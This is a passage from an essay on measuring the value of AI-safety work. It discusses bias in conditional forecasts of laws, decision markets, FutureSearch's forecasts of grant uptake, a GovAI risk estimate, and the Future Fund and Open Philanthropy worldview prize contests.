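
The experts expected mitigation to remove roughly half of each of these problems, even though the problems are very different. Mitigation may have that effect, or the experts may have been unsure what it would do and halved their first answers. Saeri and colleagues similarly note that the biggest risks had the biggest reductions in percentage points, possibly only because they had more room to fall.

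The experts also had no particular policies to judge, whereas the biological study named its safeguards. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short because more specific terms, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored people on numbers whose meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different sets of mitigations. The short description may be a reasonable compromise for setting priorities among risks, but a funder can't use the differences to score a project, because nobody knows which mitigations the experts had in mind when they gave forecasts that differed by 10 points.

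### How a good law can look harmful

Better questions and better forecasters would solve many of these problems, but the passage of a law would still be evidence of danger as well as a protection against it. Suppose again that the world is equally likely to be alarming, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or calm, with a 2% risk. A safety law would halve the risk in both, to 10% or 1%. Legislators pass it in 80% of alarming worlds and 20% of calm ones.

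A forecaster who assumes that the law passes should conclude that the world is probably alarming. If the law fails, the world is probably calm. Her two forecasts are

$$P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{law}) = 0.8\times10\% + 0.2\times1\% = 8.2\%,$$

$$P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{no law}) = 0.2\times20\% + 0.8\times2\% = 5.6\%.$$

The law's true effect is to lower the average risk by 5.5 points, from 11% if legislators never passed it to 5.5% if they always did. But the with-and-without difference is +2.6 points, which makes the law look harmful.

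Neither forecast is mistaken. In the worlds where the law passes, it cuts the average risk from 16.4% to 8.2%. The worlds where it doesn't pass have a risk of only 5.6% because most of them were calm to begin with. Subtracting one forecast from the other therefore compares dangerous worlds with the law to safer worlds without it.

Statisticians write *P*(*C* | *L*) for the probability of *C* when one learns that *L* has happened, and *P*(*C* | do(*L*)) for its probability when someone makes *L* happen. *Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making* (2026) explains the second quantity with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. To find the effect of an action, one deletes the arrow from the background conditions to the action and then sets the action directly. Here, the deleted arrow runs from danger to legislators, so danger can still cause a catastrophe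 but no longer affects whether the law passes.

The size of the error depends on how strongly danger influences the legislators. In every row of the next table, the law halves the risk in both worlds.

| Chance of passing in alarming and calm worlds | Forecast with law | Forecast without law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 5.5% | 11% | −5.5 points |
| 60% and 40% | 6.4% | 9.2% | −2.8 points |
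| 70% and 30% | 7.3% | 7.4% | −0.1 points |
| 80% and 20% | 8.2% | 5.6% | +2.6 points |

Forecasters expect danger to influence legislators. Participants in the 2023 workshop gave a 30% chance that the US would limit the computing power used to train AI by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 10% if it didn't. With those odds in the example, comparing the forecasts would show only 2.1 points of the law's 5.5-point benefit. So a realistic amount of this bias might hide most of a law's benefit without making the law look harmful.

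The bias can also make a measure look more effective than it is. A government that passes a sensible AI law may be competent in other ways that reduce the risk, so a forecaster who assumes that the law passes will also assume some of that competence.

### Holding the danger fixed

A funder who knew what confused the comparison could ask about each kind of world separately. In alarming worlds the law cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, and in calm ones from 2% to 1%. Weighting each by how likely that world was before anyone knew about the law gives the true effect:

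$$P(C\mid\text{do}(L)) = \sum_w P(w)\,P(C\mid L,w) = 0.5\times10\% + 0.5\times1\% = 5.5\%.$$

*When are time series predictions causal* (2026) proves general versions of this result. The difference between two predictions equals a causal effect if the action is effectively random, or is random once the relevant conditions are fixed.

The biological study's forecasts with and without safeguards both assume that AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, so the safeguards can't look bad merely because governments adopt them when AI is more capable. But governments might also adopt them after an attempted attack, and the question didn't specify whether there had been one.

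A panel would have to hold fixed everything that both makes the law more likely and affects the risk, such as rivalry between countries, but nothing that the law itself changes. If it also held fixed how carefully companies test their models, a law that works by making them test more would get no credit. Choosing what to hold fixed is hard even with good data.

An explicit model is another option. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert estimates to convert AI abilities into risk. It estimates that if AI let another 10% of science and engineering graduates make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti equates this increase to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed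 the report arrived at similar medians. The model can still be wrong, but its causal assumptions are explicit, so someone who disputes one can change it and see how the total changes, which isn't possible with a bare forecast.

### Markets and the moment of decision

Conditional prediction markets, which refund all bets if the condition isn't met, have the same weakness. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger dynomight, discusses a 2022 market on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year. Traders, who were playing for points, put the chance at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. A no-fly zone could well lead to clashes between NATO and Russian planes. But declaring one would also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and aggressive leaders might do other things that start a nuclear war. The prices alone can't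 separate these explanations.

When a forecast covers a decision next month and an outcome in two years, the outcome cannot have caused the decision, but a hidden factor, such as the leaders' temperament, could still cause both.

Letting the market decide which projects to fund creates another problem. Suppose a funder promises to support every project whose price ends above some threshold. A trader who thinks a project is overpriced has little reason to bet against it, because if she is right, the price will probably fall, the funder will drop the project, and she will just get her money back. As a result, dynomight argues, sceptics stay away and prices drift up.

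Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed choosing policies with such markets, disagrees. In *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances*, he argues that traders use everything they know, including about causes. If they know at least as much as the people making the decision, they learn nothing new from the decision, and the prices are the estimates a decision maker needs. If the decision makers know more, he would fix a clear time for the decision and let them or their associates trade. Prices just before that time would reflect the inside information too.

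This works in the example of the safety law. Suppose that by the eve of the vote, everyone knows whether the world is alarming or calm. If it is alarming, the prices will be 10% with the law and 20% without it. If it is calm, they will be 1% and 2%. Any remaining uncertainty about the vote is unrelated to the danger, so the difference between the prices reflects the law's actual effect.

A year earlier, though, nobody knows which kind of world it is. A trader who priced the with-law contract at its causal value of 5.5% at that point would lose money on average, because 8.2% of the worlds in which the bet stands end in catastrophe. Hanson expects traders to settle on the most accurate concept of probability, but on an early bet the profitable price is 8.2%, which is misleading about the law's effect. One of his readers points out that some causes may stay hidden to the end. For example, the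 firing of a chief executive could reveal that an enemy who wants to wreck the company has won a struggle that outsiders couldn't see. Hanson's answer to this depends on insiders trading.

Hanson seems to be right about forecasts made just before a well-understood decision, and dynomight about nearly all others, including most forecasts of AI catastrophe. Panels make those forecasts years before the decision, and ministers may act on secret briefings. A funder could still apply Hanson's argument by repeating the questions just before a vote and showing the panel everything the legislators have seen.

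### Deciding at random

Deciding by coin toss would solve the problem completely. If chance decides whether the law passes, its passage is not evidence about the world, and the forecasts are the 5.5% and 11% in the table's top row. But a decision maker who always tossed a coin would have no use for forecasts. The remedy dynomight describes is to roll a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, the organiser cancels the bets and the decision maker chooses freely, perhaps with the help of the prices. On a 20, the bets stand and the decision maker tosses a coin. Traders can win or lose only when the choice is random, so they should bet on the causal effect.

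For research, dynomight suggests that a funder collect proposals for expensive trials and run a market on the result of each. The funder would finance 5% of them at random, pay the successful traders, and use the prices in the other markets to choose more trials. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm, who showed that in certain decision markets a fully informed trader can profit by getting the worse option chosen. It also cites later work by Yiling Chen and others on why the decision rule needs some randomness.

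No parliament will decide safety laws at random, although a foundation could award small grants that way. For laws, dynomight mentions a proposal by Hanson to let bets stand only if an election is nearly tied, so that the winner is close to random. A panel could similarly forecast the risk if a bill passes by one vote and if it fails by one vote. Apart from the bill's effects, AI should look about equally dangerous in both cases. A narrow defeat might lead to a second attempt or a bitter dispute, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be much better than comparing all the worlds where the bill passes with all the worlds where it doesn't.

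Even when decisions are made at random, a bet on catastrophe still takes decades to pay out. *Carroll Mechanisms* considers markets that pay traders without anyone ever observing the outcome, and concludes that traders will be truthful only if they have a common prior, meaning they disagree only because they have seen different evidence. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project on AI risk probably don't meet that condition, given how little two months of shared evidence changed their minds.

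The easiest substitute is to ask the panel to imagine that a coin toss will either impose this law tomorrow or rule it out, and to estimate the risk in each case. Karger and colleagues' instruction to imagine a policy that takes effect at once, with all else constant, comes close to this. Nobody can ever check the answers, but they address the right question, which is how much the law itself would change the risk.

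### Policies and indicators

People can choose to pass a law but can't choose the result of an honest test, so a forecast that depends on a test result is useful for interpreting that result rather than for estimating what an intervention would achieve. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to suppose that someone repeated the laboratory trial with newer models. If 25% of the novices with language models succeeded, against 5% of those without, the median forecast of a large outbreak in 2028 would be 0.7% rather than 0.3%. If half of the novices with language models succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The trial would be an indicator of the risk, not a cause of it, so cancelling it would not make anyone safer.

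In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues studied indicators of AI risk. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. A typical interview produced a series of increasingly strong warnings at successive dates, with a new estimate of the risk at each. McCaslin and colleagues turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast would change depending on whether it happened.

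McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, in the same sense as the 2023 project. Write *U* for extinction and *c* for the event in question. Then

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U\mid c),P(U)\big) + P(\text{not }c)\,D\big(P(U\mid\text{not }c),P(U)\big),$$

where *D* measures how far a new probability *a* is from an old one *b*:

$$D(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

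This is the improvement in logarithmic score that the forecaster expects from learning the answer. An event that would completely change her mind still scores low if she thinks it almost certainly won't happen. Dividing by the score for learning *U* itself gives the share of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms. The highest-scoring question in the comparison, at 6.34%, was about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective. A platform question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%.

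Restrictions on computing power may still work, since McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal or ask the experts whether they were. In the example of the alarming and calm worlds, learning whether the law passed would remove about 0.5% of a forecaster's uncertainty about catastrophe. Learning which kind of world she is in would remove about 9%, but people can change only the law. If legislators passed the law in 70% of alarming worlds and 30% of calm ones, she would learn almost nothing about the risk from its passage, even though the law would still halve that risk.

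The trees may be more useful for deciding what to hold fixed. Another high-scoring question was whether developers will have to disable an AI system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it seeks power. A panel could forecast the risk with and without a law, first assuming that this has happened by the time legislators vote, and then assuming that it hasn't. Weighting the two differences in risk by the probability of each case would remove one of the main reasons a good law might look bad.

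## Forecasting what a single grant would change

A donation is a simpler decision than a law. One donor makes it, usually within weeks, and can't easily get the money back. In the summer of 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecaster, used it to estimate what donations to AI safety projects would achieve. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 proposals that were open on 31 July, with funding goals from $50,000 to $2.9 million. For each one, the system forecast the chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of the remaining amount or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57, or about $3 per proposal.

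Success here means that someone outside the project uses its work. FutureSearch did not forecast how much any grant would lower the risk of catastrophe, so its results are at best half of the score a funder wants.

### Asking about the donation

Donors want to know what a grant would cause, but an ordinary conditional forecast also reflects what the grant reveals about the project. In an example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 put the chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion at 62% if Congress paused the training of frontier models before the end of 2026, and at 8% if it didn't. Its explanation was that only a severe shock could make Congress act so fast. Grants have a milder version of this problem. Careful donors mostly fund promising projects, so learning that a project received a grant is a reason to expect it to succeed, even if the money makes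 no difference.

To address this, FutureSearch gives the forecaster an extra paragraph of instructions to imagine advising the donor just before the decision and to treat each amount as a separate hypothetical. According to *Decision*, part of the company's documentation, the forecaster also researches all the amounts together, which should help shared errors cancel.

According to FutureSearch, the method works if a particular person makes the decision, gives the forecaster the relevant background, decides soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Grants fit these conditions well. But FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* notes that nobody told the forecaster anything about the donor in this exercise. A gift from a foundation whose judgment others respect may do more than the same sum from a stranger. FutureSearch says the method comes from practice rather than theory. It judged the method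 by reading the forecaster's reasoning, which is much weaker evidence than comparing the forecasts with what grants achieved.

The forecaster also has to predict what other donors will do. If one donor gives nothing, others may fill the gap, so the forecast at $0 doesn't describe an unfunded project. A large public gift may attract more donors or persuade them that their help isn't needed. FutureSearch counts all of these reactions as effects of the gift, and they matter a good deal in its published rationales. Timaeus, a research group, had merged into a large new nonprofit, which helps explain why meeting its $589,000 goal would raise its chance of success only from 46% to 49%. The researcher Abram Demski already had funding through 2026, and the forecaster thought that meeting his goal in full might displace later grants.

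### Gains in uptake, and gains per dollar

FutureSearch's basic question was whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor would take a costly and publicly documented action that relies on the project's work from after 1 August 2026. It chose this kind of uptake because impact is hard to measure, and people disagree about how much good an outcome such as a whistleblower law would do. It takes uptake as a strong sign that the community finds the work valuable. FutureSearch wrote a specific version for each proposal. The table lists eight of these questions, with the gain per dollar calculated from FutureSearch's figures.

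| Proposal | What counts as uptake | Chance at $0 | Chance if fully funded | Gain | Goal | Gain per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its projects | 16% | 26% | 10 points | $50,000 | 200 points |
| Abram Demski | Two safety groups adopt his research | 22% | 33% | 11 points | $144,000 | 76 points |
| Token taxes | An official document cites its policy memo | 41% | 62% | 21 points | $370,000 | 57 points |
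| ControlAI | Its public statements list 250 parliamentarians | 39% | 70% | 31 points | $1 million | 31 points |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | 7% | 15% | 8 points | $450,000 | 18 points |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Official proceedings cite its journalism twice | 78% | 81% | 3 points | $171,000 | 18 points |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or cites its work on proving how a model was trained | 11% | 27% | 16 points | $2.47 million | 6 points |
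| Transluce | Two leading labs or government institutes report using its tools | 21% | 31% | 10 points | $1.96 million | 5 points |

FutureSearch listed the proposals by gain, which put the campaign group ControlAI first, but warned that this order doesn't show which are most worth funding. Ranked by gain per dollar, ControlAI drops to sixth of the 18, and AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for newcomers, rises from joint twelfth to first. The four best proposals per dollar are the top three in the table and a theoretical project by Thane Ruthenis. Funding all four would cost $764,000 and gain 55 points, or about 0.55 expected extra successes, compared with 0.31 from the $1 million for ControlAI.

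Dividing a project's total gain by its full funding goal hides diminishing returns. The first $250,000 for ControlAI raises its chance from 39% to 54%, or 60 percentage points per million dollars, while the other $750,000 adds only 16 points, or 21 per million. PauseAI US gains 30 points per million from its first $100,000 and 14 per million from the rest. A donor with a limited budget should therefore compare what the next dollar would do at each project, and partly funding several projects may well achieve more than fully funding one.

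The calculation also magnifies errors for small projects. If the forecast gain is wrong by 5 points, AI Safety Camp's figure changes by 100 points per million and ControlAI's by 5. The camp's 10-point gain is somewhat doubtful. According to the rationale, the main obstacle is how strictly the question defines adoption, not whether the camp can afford to run, so it isn't obvious why $50,000 would help so much.

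The full cost of a grant also includes any money it leads other donors to give. If a $1 million gift led others to give ControlAI another $500,000, the 31 points would have cost philanthropy $1.5 million, or about 21 points per million. Two donors could also each expect the other to fund a project, and both conclude that their own gift would change nothing. FutureSearch lets users replace its assumptions, for example by telling the forecaster that nobody else will fund a project the donor turns down.

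The gain also depends on the threshold FutureSearch chose. It expects $250,000 to bring ControlAI another 25 to 45 signatures. If the final count roughly follows a normal distribution that fits this estimate and the three forecasts, ControlAI would end up with about 224 parliamentarians without the grant and 298 with $1 million. If the question had asked about 150 parliamentarians instead of 250, the $1 million would have raised the forecast by only about 16 points, because the campaign would probably have reached 150 anyway. With a threshold of 400, it would have raised the forecast by about 11 points. The same 74 extra signatures can therefore look like a large or small effect, and FutureSearch used a different kind of threshold for each of the 18 proposals.

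### The missing half of the calculation

To get from uptake to catastrophe, a funder needs a second estimate:

$$\text{fall in risk} = \text{gain in uptake} \times \text{fall in risk if uptake occurs.}$$

FutureSearch estimates only the gain in uptake. At $100 million per basis point, a $1 million grant has to remove a hundredth of a basis point of risk to be worth funding. ControlAI gains 0.31 of an uptake, so 250 signatures would have to remove about 0.03 basis points. For AI Safety Camp, two adopted projects would have to remove 0.005 basis points. Nobody has estimated how much risk the signatures or the projects would actually remove, and the ranking depends on it. If the signatures remove more than about six and a half times as much risk as the adopted projects, ControlAI is the better use of money despite its lower gain per dollar.

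The second factor can differ greatly even between similar campaigns. lgonza and a co-author, members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, compared ControlAI's UK campaign with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI recruited 125 parliamentarians in sixteen months with about three staff working on it, among the fastest rates they found. They concede that signatures are not the same as policy influence. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law gathered 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008.

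ControlAI's signatures have not changed the law so far. On 11 September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support a ban on building superintelligence. The government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). According to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, ControlAI drew up the bill itself, and private members' bills like this one very rarely become law. The campaign may still succeed, but a donor could have an accurate forecast of the 250 signatures and still have little idea how much safer they would make anyone.

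The second factor could also be negative. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions on AI are likely to increase the risk, so on their view a grant that brings a ban closer does harm, and a more successful campaign does more harm. A safety technique that companies adopt mainly because it helps sell their products might speed up AI development. Uptake counts in a project's favour in all of these cases, even if it raises the risk.

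### How precise the forecasts are

FutureSearch gave three of the proposals to a second AI agent, Claude Code, with the same background and instructions. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, the two gave similar chances of success without a grant, 21% and 25%. For ControlAI, FutureSearch gave 39% and Claude gave 55%, because Claude accepted the campaign's own count of supporters while FutureSearch checked who would qualify.

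Claude gave the GPAI Policy Lab's project a 28% chance without the grant, and FutureSearch gave it 11%. That 17-point gap is larger than the 16 points FutureSearch expects a $2.47 million grant to add. This time Claude had found evidence that FutureSearch missed, including that the lab's head sits on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI Act.

The two agents might disagree about the baseline and still both forecast that the grant adds 16 points. But if the grant multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting point, then FutureSearch's rise from 11% to 27% corresponds to a rise from 28% to 54% for Claude, or 26 points. FutureSearch published Claude's baselines but not its forecasts with the grant, so it isn't clear how far the two agents disagree about the grant's effect. At $3 a proposal, it would be cheap to run several agents on all 18 proposals at all three amounts and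 publish the spread of the gains, and this would be well worth doing before a donor gives $1 million.

FutureSearch says that its forecaster beats all leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions, but these forecasts won't resolve until the end of 2028. Even then, the outcomes will be only weak evidence of whether the forecasts were right. The forecasts imply about 8.5 successes among the 18 if donors met every goal and 5.9 if they gave nothing, but chance alone would typically move the count by nearly two.

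Until then, the nearest evidence comes from people who forecast the results of their own grants. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) examined 743 resolved forecasts by Open Philanthropy staff. They were mostly well calibrated. When they gave something a 60% chance, for instance, it happened about 60% of the time. They were much worse at telling successes from failures. Their mean Brier score was 0.217, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gets 0.25. They usually scored their own forecasts, which may have made the results look better, and they had made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes. FutureSearch's system read an average of 39 pages per proposal and may do better.

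GiveWell, a charity evaluator, checked 198 of its own resolved forecasts and found that its researchers were slightly too optimistic about outcomes they considered likely, and that both they and their grantees often expected work to finish too soon (*Making Predictions about Our Grants*, 2024). A similar delay of six months could eliminate most of the gain in the GPAI Policy Lab's forecast, because FutureSearch expects a well-funded lab to have usable prototypes between late 2027 and the middle of 2028.

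Neither organisation's check measures the difference a grant makes, since both followed projects they had chosen to fund. A group of large funders could measure it by choosing at random among proposals of similar merit. The 18 gains average 14 points, from 33% to 47%. Detecting a difference that large would take about 180 funded and 180 unfunded projects, at the usual 5% threshold and 80% power. That is a lot, but far fewer than the 3,100 grants needed to detect a one-basis-point effect on a catastrophe forecast, and the results would arrive within three years. The best argument for forecasting uptake is that a funder can eventually find out whether the forecasts were accurate.

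### Estimating the fall in risk directly

Some people have tried to estimate the effect on catastrophe in a single step. The best-known such estimate for a single organisation may be the one that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at Oxford, cuts existential risk by 8.1 basis points. It comes from *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022). Sempere also wrote the essay on funding thresholds, under the name NunoSempere.

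Sempere gave a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across the board) before 2030. If so, there was a 30% chance that it would happen in Britain, and if it did, a 90% chance that the company DeepMind would be responsible. GovAI's work would then raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying these gives

$$0.12 \times 0.30 \times 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.00162,$$

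or 16.2 basis points, twice the published figure. Sempere probably multiplied by the initial 50% as well, but the step from 50% to 55% already takes that into account.

The same post then replaces each number with a range and reports an average of 52 basis points. The ranges it lists average about 5, so the decimal point seems to be misplaced. The post then values a reduction of 72 basis points at $7.2 billion to $72 billion, though 72 matches neither earlier figure. At the same price per basis point, 16.2 basis points would be worth $1.6 billion to $16 billion, and 5 would be worth $500 million to $5 billion.

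GovAI still looks like an outstanding opportunity after all these corrections, because its budget was a tiny fraction of even the lowest value. That conclusion depends far more on the 5-point improvement. Sempere chose that number mainly because Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had taken a senior strategy post at DeepMind, but says the right number could be below 0.5 or above 5. At 0.5, the answer would be 1.6 basis points. The estimate may also be too low in one respect, because it covers only one route to a safer outcome, through AGI built in Britain before 2030.

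*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* makes its career estimates in a similar way, using models it describes as "extremely naive and simple".

Direct estimates address the question that FutureSearch leaves out, and readers can inspect their assumptions. Readers can find the errors in Sempere's figures by redoing the arithmetic, whereas FutureSearch gives reasons for its 11% for the GPAI Policy Lab but no calculation to check. The weakness of direct estimates is that people seem to have only a rough idea of the quantities involved. In the experiment that gave the post its title, six researchers compared the value of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2018. Five of them used two methods, and in many cases the same person's two 90% ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. After an hour's discussion the group mostly agreed, which could mean that they had pooled their knowledge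 or deferred to one another.

The researchers tended to think that most of the value lay in one or two grants, and one attributed 71% of the total to the GovAI grant alone. If that is typical, the value of success varies between projects much more than the chance of success does, and FutureSearch has estimated the factor that matters less for choosing between them. A funder could combine the approaches by multiplying FutureSearch's estimate of the gain in uptake by a separate panel's estimate of how much each kind of uptake would lower the risk. The result would probably still be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but the funder would know where the uncertainty came from.

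### Which work does well on uptake

Projects do best when public recognition is part of what they produce. Of the 18 projects, ControlAI and Evitable, both campaign groups, have the largest gains, and three of the next four need citations from governments, official proceedings or the press. PauseAI US, also a campaign group, does less well. It needs ten members of Congress to sign one letter, and its forecast reaches only 15% even with full funding.

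Work that people use in private does worse. According to FutureSearch, many labs and government institutes use Transluce's tools, but their published evaluations usually name outside testing partners and seldom mention the software. A researcher who privately persuades a company to cancel a dangerous release would leave no public record.

Older work doesn't count either, because the question covers only material from after 1 August 2026. If a government relied in 2028 on *AI 2027*, the scenario the AI Futures Project is best known for, that would add nothing to the project's score. This rule makes sense for judging a new grant, which can't have paid for an old report. But the 2028 deadline also disadvantages research that takes a long time to find a use. Demski's research on how an AI system could trust its successors, for example, may not matter until the early 2030s, if at all.

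For AI Safety Camp, the definition of uptake excludes cases where an organisation hires a participant, though a hire may be the most valuable result of a programme that introduces people to the field. Uptake suited some projects so badly that FutureSearch left them out, including Mox (a community resource) and Doom Debates (which tries to raise public awareness). Several of the research questions also count adoption by other safety groups, which partly measures whether a project fits what the field already believes.

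A funder can choose an outcome closer to the danger, such as a binding law instead of signatures. That makes the missing factor easier to judge but the grant's effect harder to detect. For example, if 250 signatures would raise the chance of a law by 5 percentage points, ControlAI's $1 million would raise it by about 1.6 points. This is a tenth of the gap between the two AI agents' baselines for the same campaign.

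## Paying for arguments that change estimates

If arguments alone can change a forecast, the forecast is a poor measure of safety work. But a funder that doubts its own estimates may want to pay for arguments that might change them. Two funders tried this in 2022 and 2023, and a forecasting tournament paid people partly for persuading one another.

### The Future Fund's prize

The Future Fund, the charity that FTX financed, had hundreds of millions of dollars to allocate, and its plans depended heavily on its views about AI. Its staff thought outsiders had not examined those views closely enough. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) stated three probabilities and offered money to anyone whose published analysis changed one of them enough. They defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that would transform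 the world as much as such a system would.

| Proposition | Starting estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically curtails humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no such prize |

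The starting estimates came from Nick Beckstead, who led the Fund and described them as betting odds he would consider fair. An entrant who convinced him that the risk from misaligned AI was 35% would earn as much as one who convinced him it was 7%. This made sense because the Fund was buying information, but it meant that entrants earned nothing extra for lowering the forecast rather than raising it.

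The thresholds required different amounts of evidence. Evidence multiplies the odds, so lowering the estimate from 15% to 7% takes evidence that favours safety by about 2.3 to 1, and raising it to 35% takes evidence that favours danger by about 3.1 to 1. For the $1.5 million prizes, the ratios are 5.7 to 1 for safety and 17 to 1 for danger. To win the same prize, an entrant who thought catastrophe very likely therefore needed much stronger evidence than one who thought it very unlikely.

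Entrants could also win without changing the estimates. The Fund offered $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of the questions and another $200,000 for the standard critique of the Fund's position. It promised $50,000 prizes for the three most informative entries and $15,000 prizes for at least three more. It would not pay for an analysis it thought harmful to publish, however much the analysis changed the estimates.

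The Fund conceded in its announcement that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety might be reluctant to admit that the money was wasted. As a check, Good Judgment would choose a jury of superforecasters to read the most popular entries and name any that had unfairly missed a prize. If the jury thought an entry deserved one of the large prizes, the Fund would pay at least $200,000 for it, but for no more than one entry per subject. An entrant whom Beckstead wrongly rejected could therefore count on less than half of the smallest large prize.

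The jury never ruled on the entries because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the contest's December deadline, and the Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Some entries had already been posted, including Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", which is listed on the Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page. The contest therefore didn't test whether a $500,000 prize could produce an argument that moved Beckstead's estimate by 8 points.

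### Objections to the prize

Readers of the announcement pointed out that a funder can also benefit from learning that its estimate is right. One, Pablo, argued that a funder that expects to change its mind less in future can sensibly give away more of its money now. Beckstead called this reasonable but thought a prize for confirmation would be hard to explain simply. He also thought the best way to make an estimate robust was to see the best arguments against it. People who agreed with him could still try for the $200,000 reference prize, compared with $500,000 for disagreeing successfully.

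Paying for arguments that confirm a forecast is hard, because an excellent defence of a 15% chance of catastrophe and a worthless one both leave the forecast at 15%. The funder would have to judge the quality of the argument directly, which measuring changes in the forecast was supposed to make unnecessary.

Entrants also had to guess what Beckstead believed and why. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, began writing a case for high risk but didn't know which of Beckstead's beliefs to attack, since the two had probably read the same arguments. Beckstead answered that he broadly agreed with Carlsmith's analysis of power-seeking AI and would probably change his mind if someone showed that its premises deserved different probabilities. In response to the announcement, the blogger nostalgebraist wrote that outside experts had already criticised the research Beckstead relied on, apparently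 without effect, and that other experts would want to know why before spending weeks on an entry. Tom Davidson, who wrote some of that research, disputed this. He had answered every review, and he thought several objected to false precision rather than to estimates that were too high or too low.

If the prize money for an argument depends on one reader's beliefs, the same essay can win $500,000 or nothing. Another commenter, Yonatan Cale, worried that if nobody won, the Fund might take this as strong evidence for its views, when entrants had only attacked arguments it didn't rely on.

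The prize also did little for people who were working on solutions. A commenter called howdoyousay? argued that AI safety would need more solutions whether the risk was 7% or 35%, and that the contest would not produce any. Michael Dickens had thought it would be very difficult to cut Beckstead's estimate from 15% to 1.5%. He thought it might be easier to convince Beckstead that alignment would cost ten times as much as he expected, and that this would matter just as much to the value of a grant. Beckstead told Dickens that the Fund had wanted to start with something it could explain and judge cleanly.

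A solution to alignment could technically have won, since, as another reader, Emrik, noted, a cheap, working method would itself lower the estimate of catastrophe. But this would have helped only someone who more or less solved the whole problem. Researchers whose published work cut the estimate from 15% to 14% would have made a very large contribution by the field's standards and still fallen 7 points short of the threshold.

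NunoSempere proposed replacing the thresholds with a fixed payment per bit of evidence, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. On this scale, the move from 15% to 7% is about 1.2 bits. Thresholds can give the whole prize to whichever of two essays comes second, although the rules allowed the Fund to split the credit. They also encourage an entrant with evidence on both sides to publish only one side.

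Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, defended giving larger rewards to arguments that change estimates more. Suppose a funder splits its budget evenly between preparing for early AGI and preparing for late AGI. If its estimate for early AGI rises from 50% to 51%, it moves 1% of its budget, and that money does roughly 1% more good. If the estimate rises by 10 points instead, the funder moves ten times as much money, and the improvement per dollar is about ten times as large. The larger change is therefore worth about a hundred times as much. NunoSempere accepted that large changes might be much more valuable to the Fund, but still thought that paying for information was harder to distort than paying for changed minds.

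### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran its own contest in 2023, with less money and different judges than the Future Fund's. It did this partly so that people who had started entries for the Future Fund would not waste their work. It offered $225,000 in six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043 or of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

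Open Philanthropy's (2023) rules dropped the thresholds. Judges gave 67% of the weight to how much an essay uncovered considerations that changed their beliefs, and 33% to how well it clarified concepts. An essay could also count as informative if it changed the spread of a judge's estimates but not the central one, or showed which research was worth doing next. This partly answered the objection that the Future Fund had paid only for changes in estimates.

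Open Philanthropy kept its judges anonymous so that entrants would not tailor their entries to one person's beliefs. It said that the judges' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. A persuasive case for 20% would therefore have raised some judges' estimates and lowered others', and the average might not have changed.

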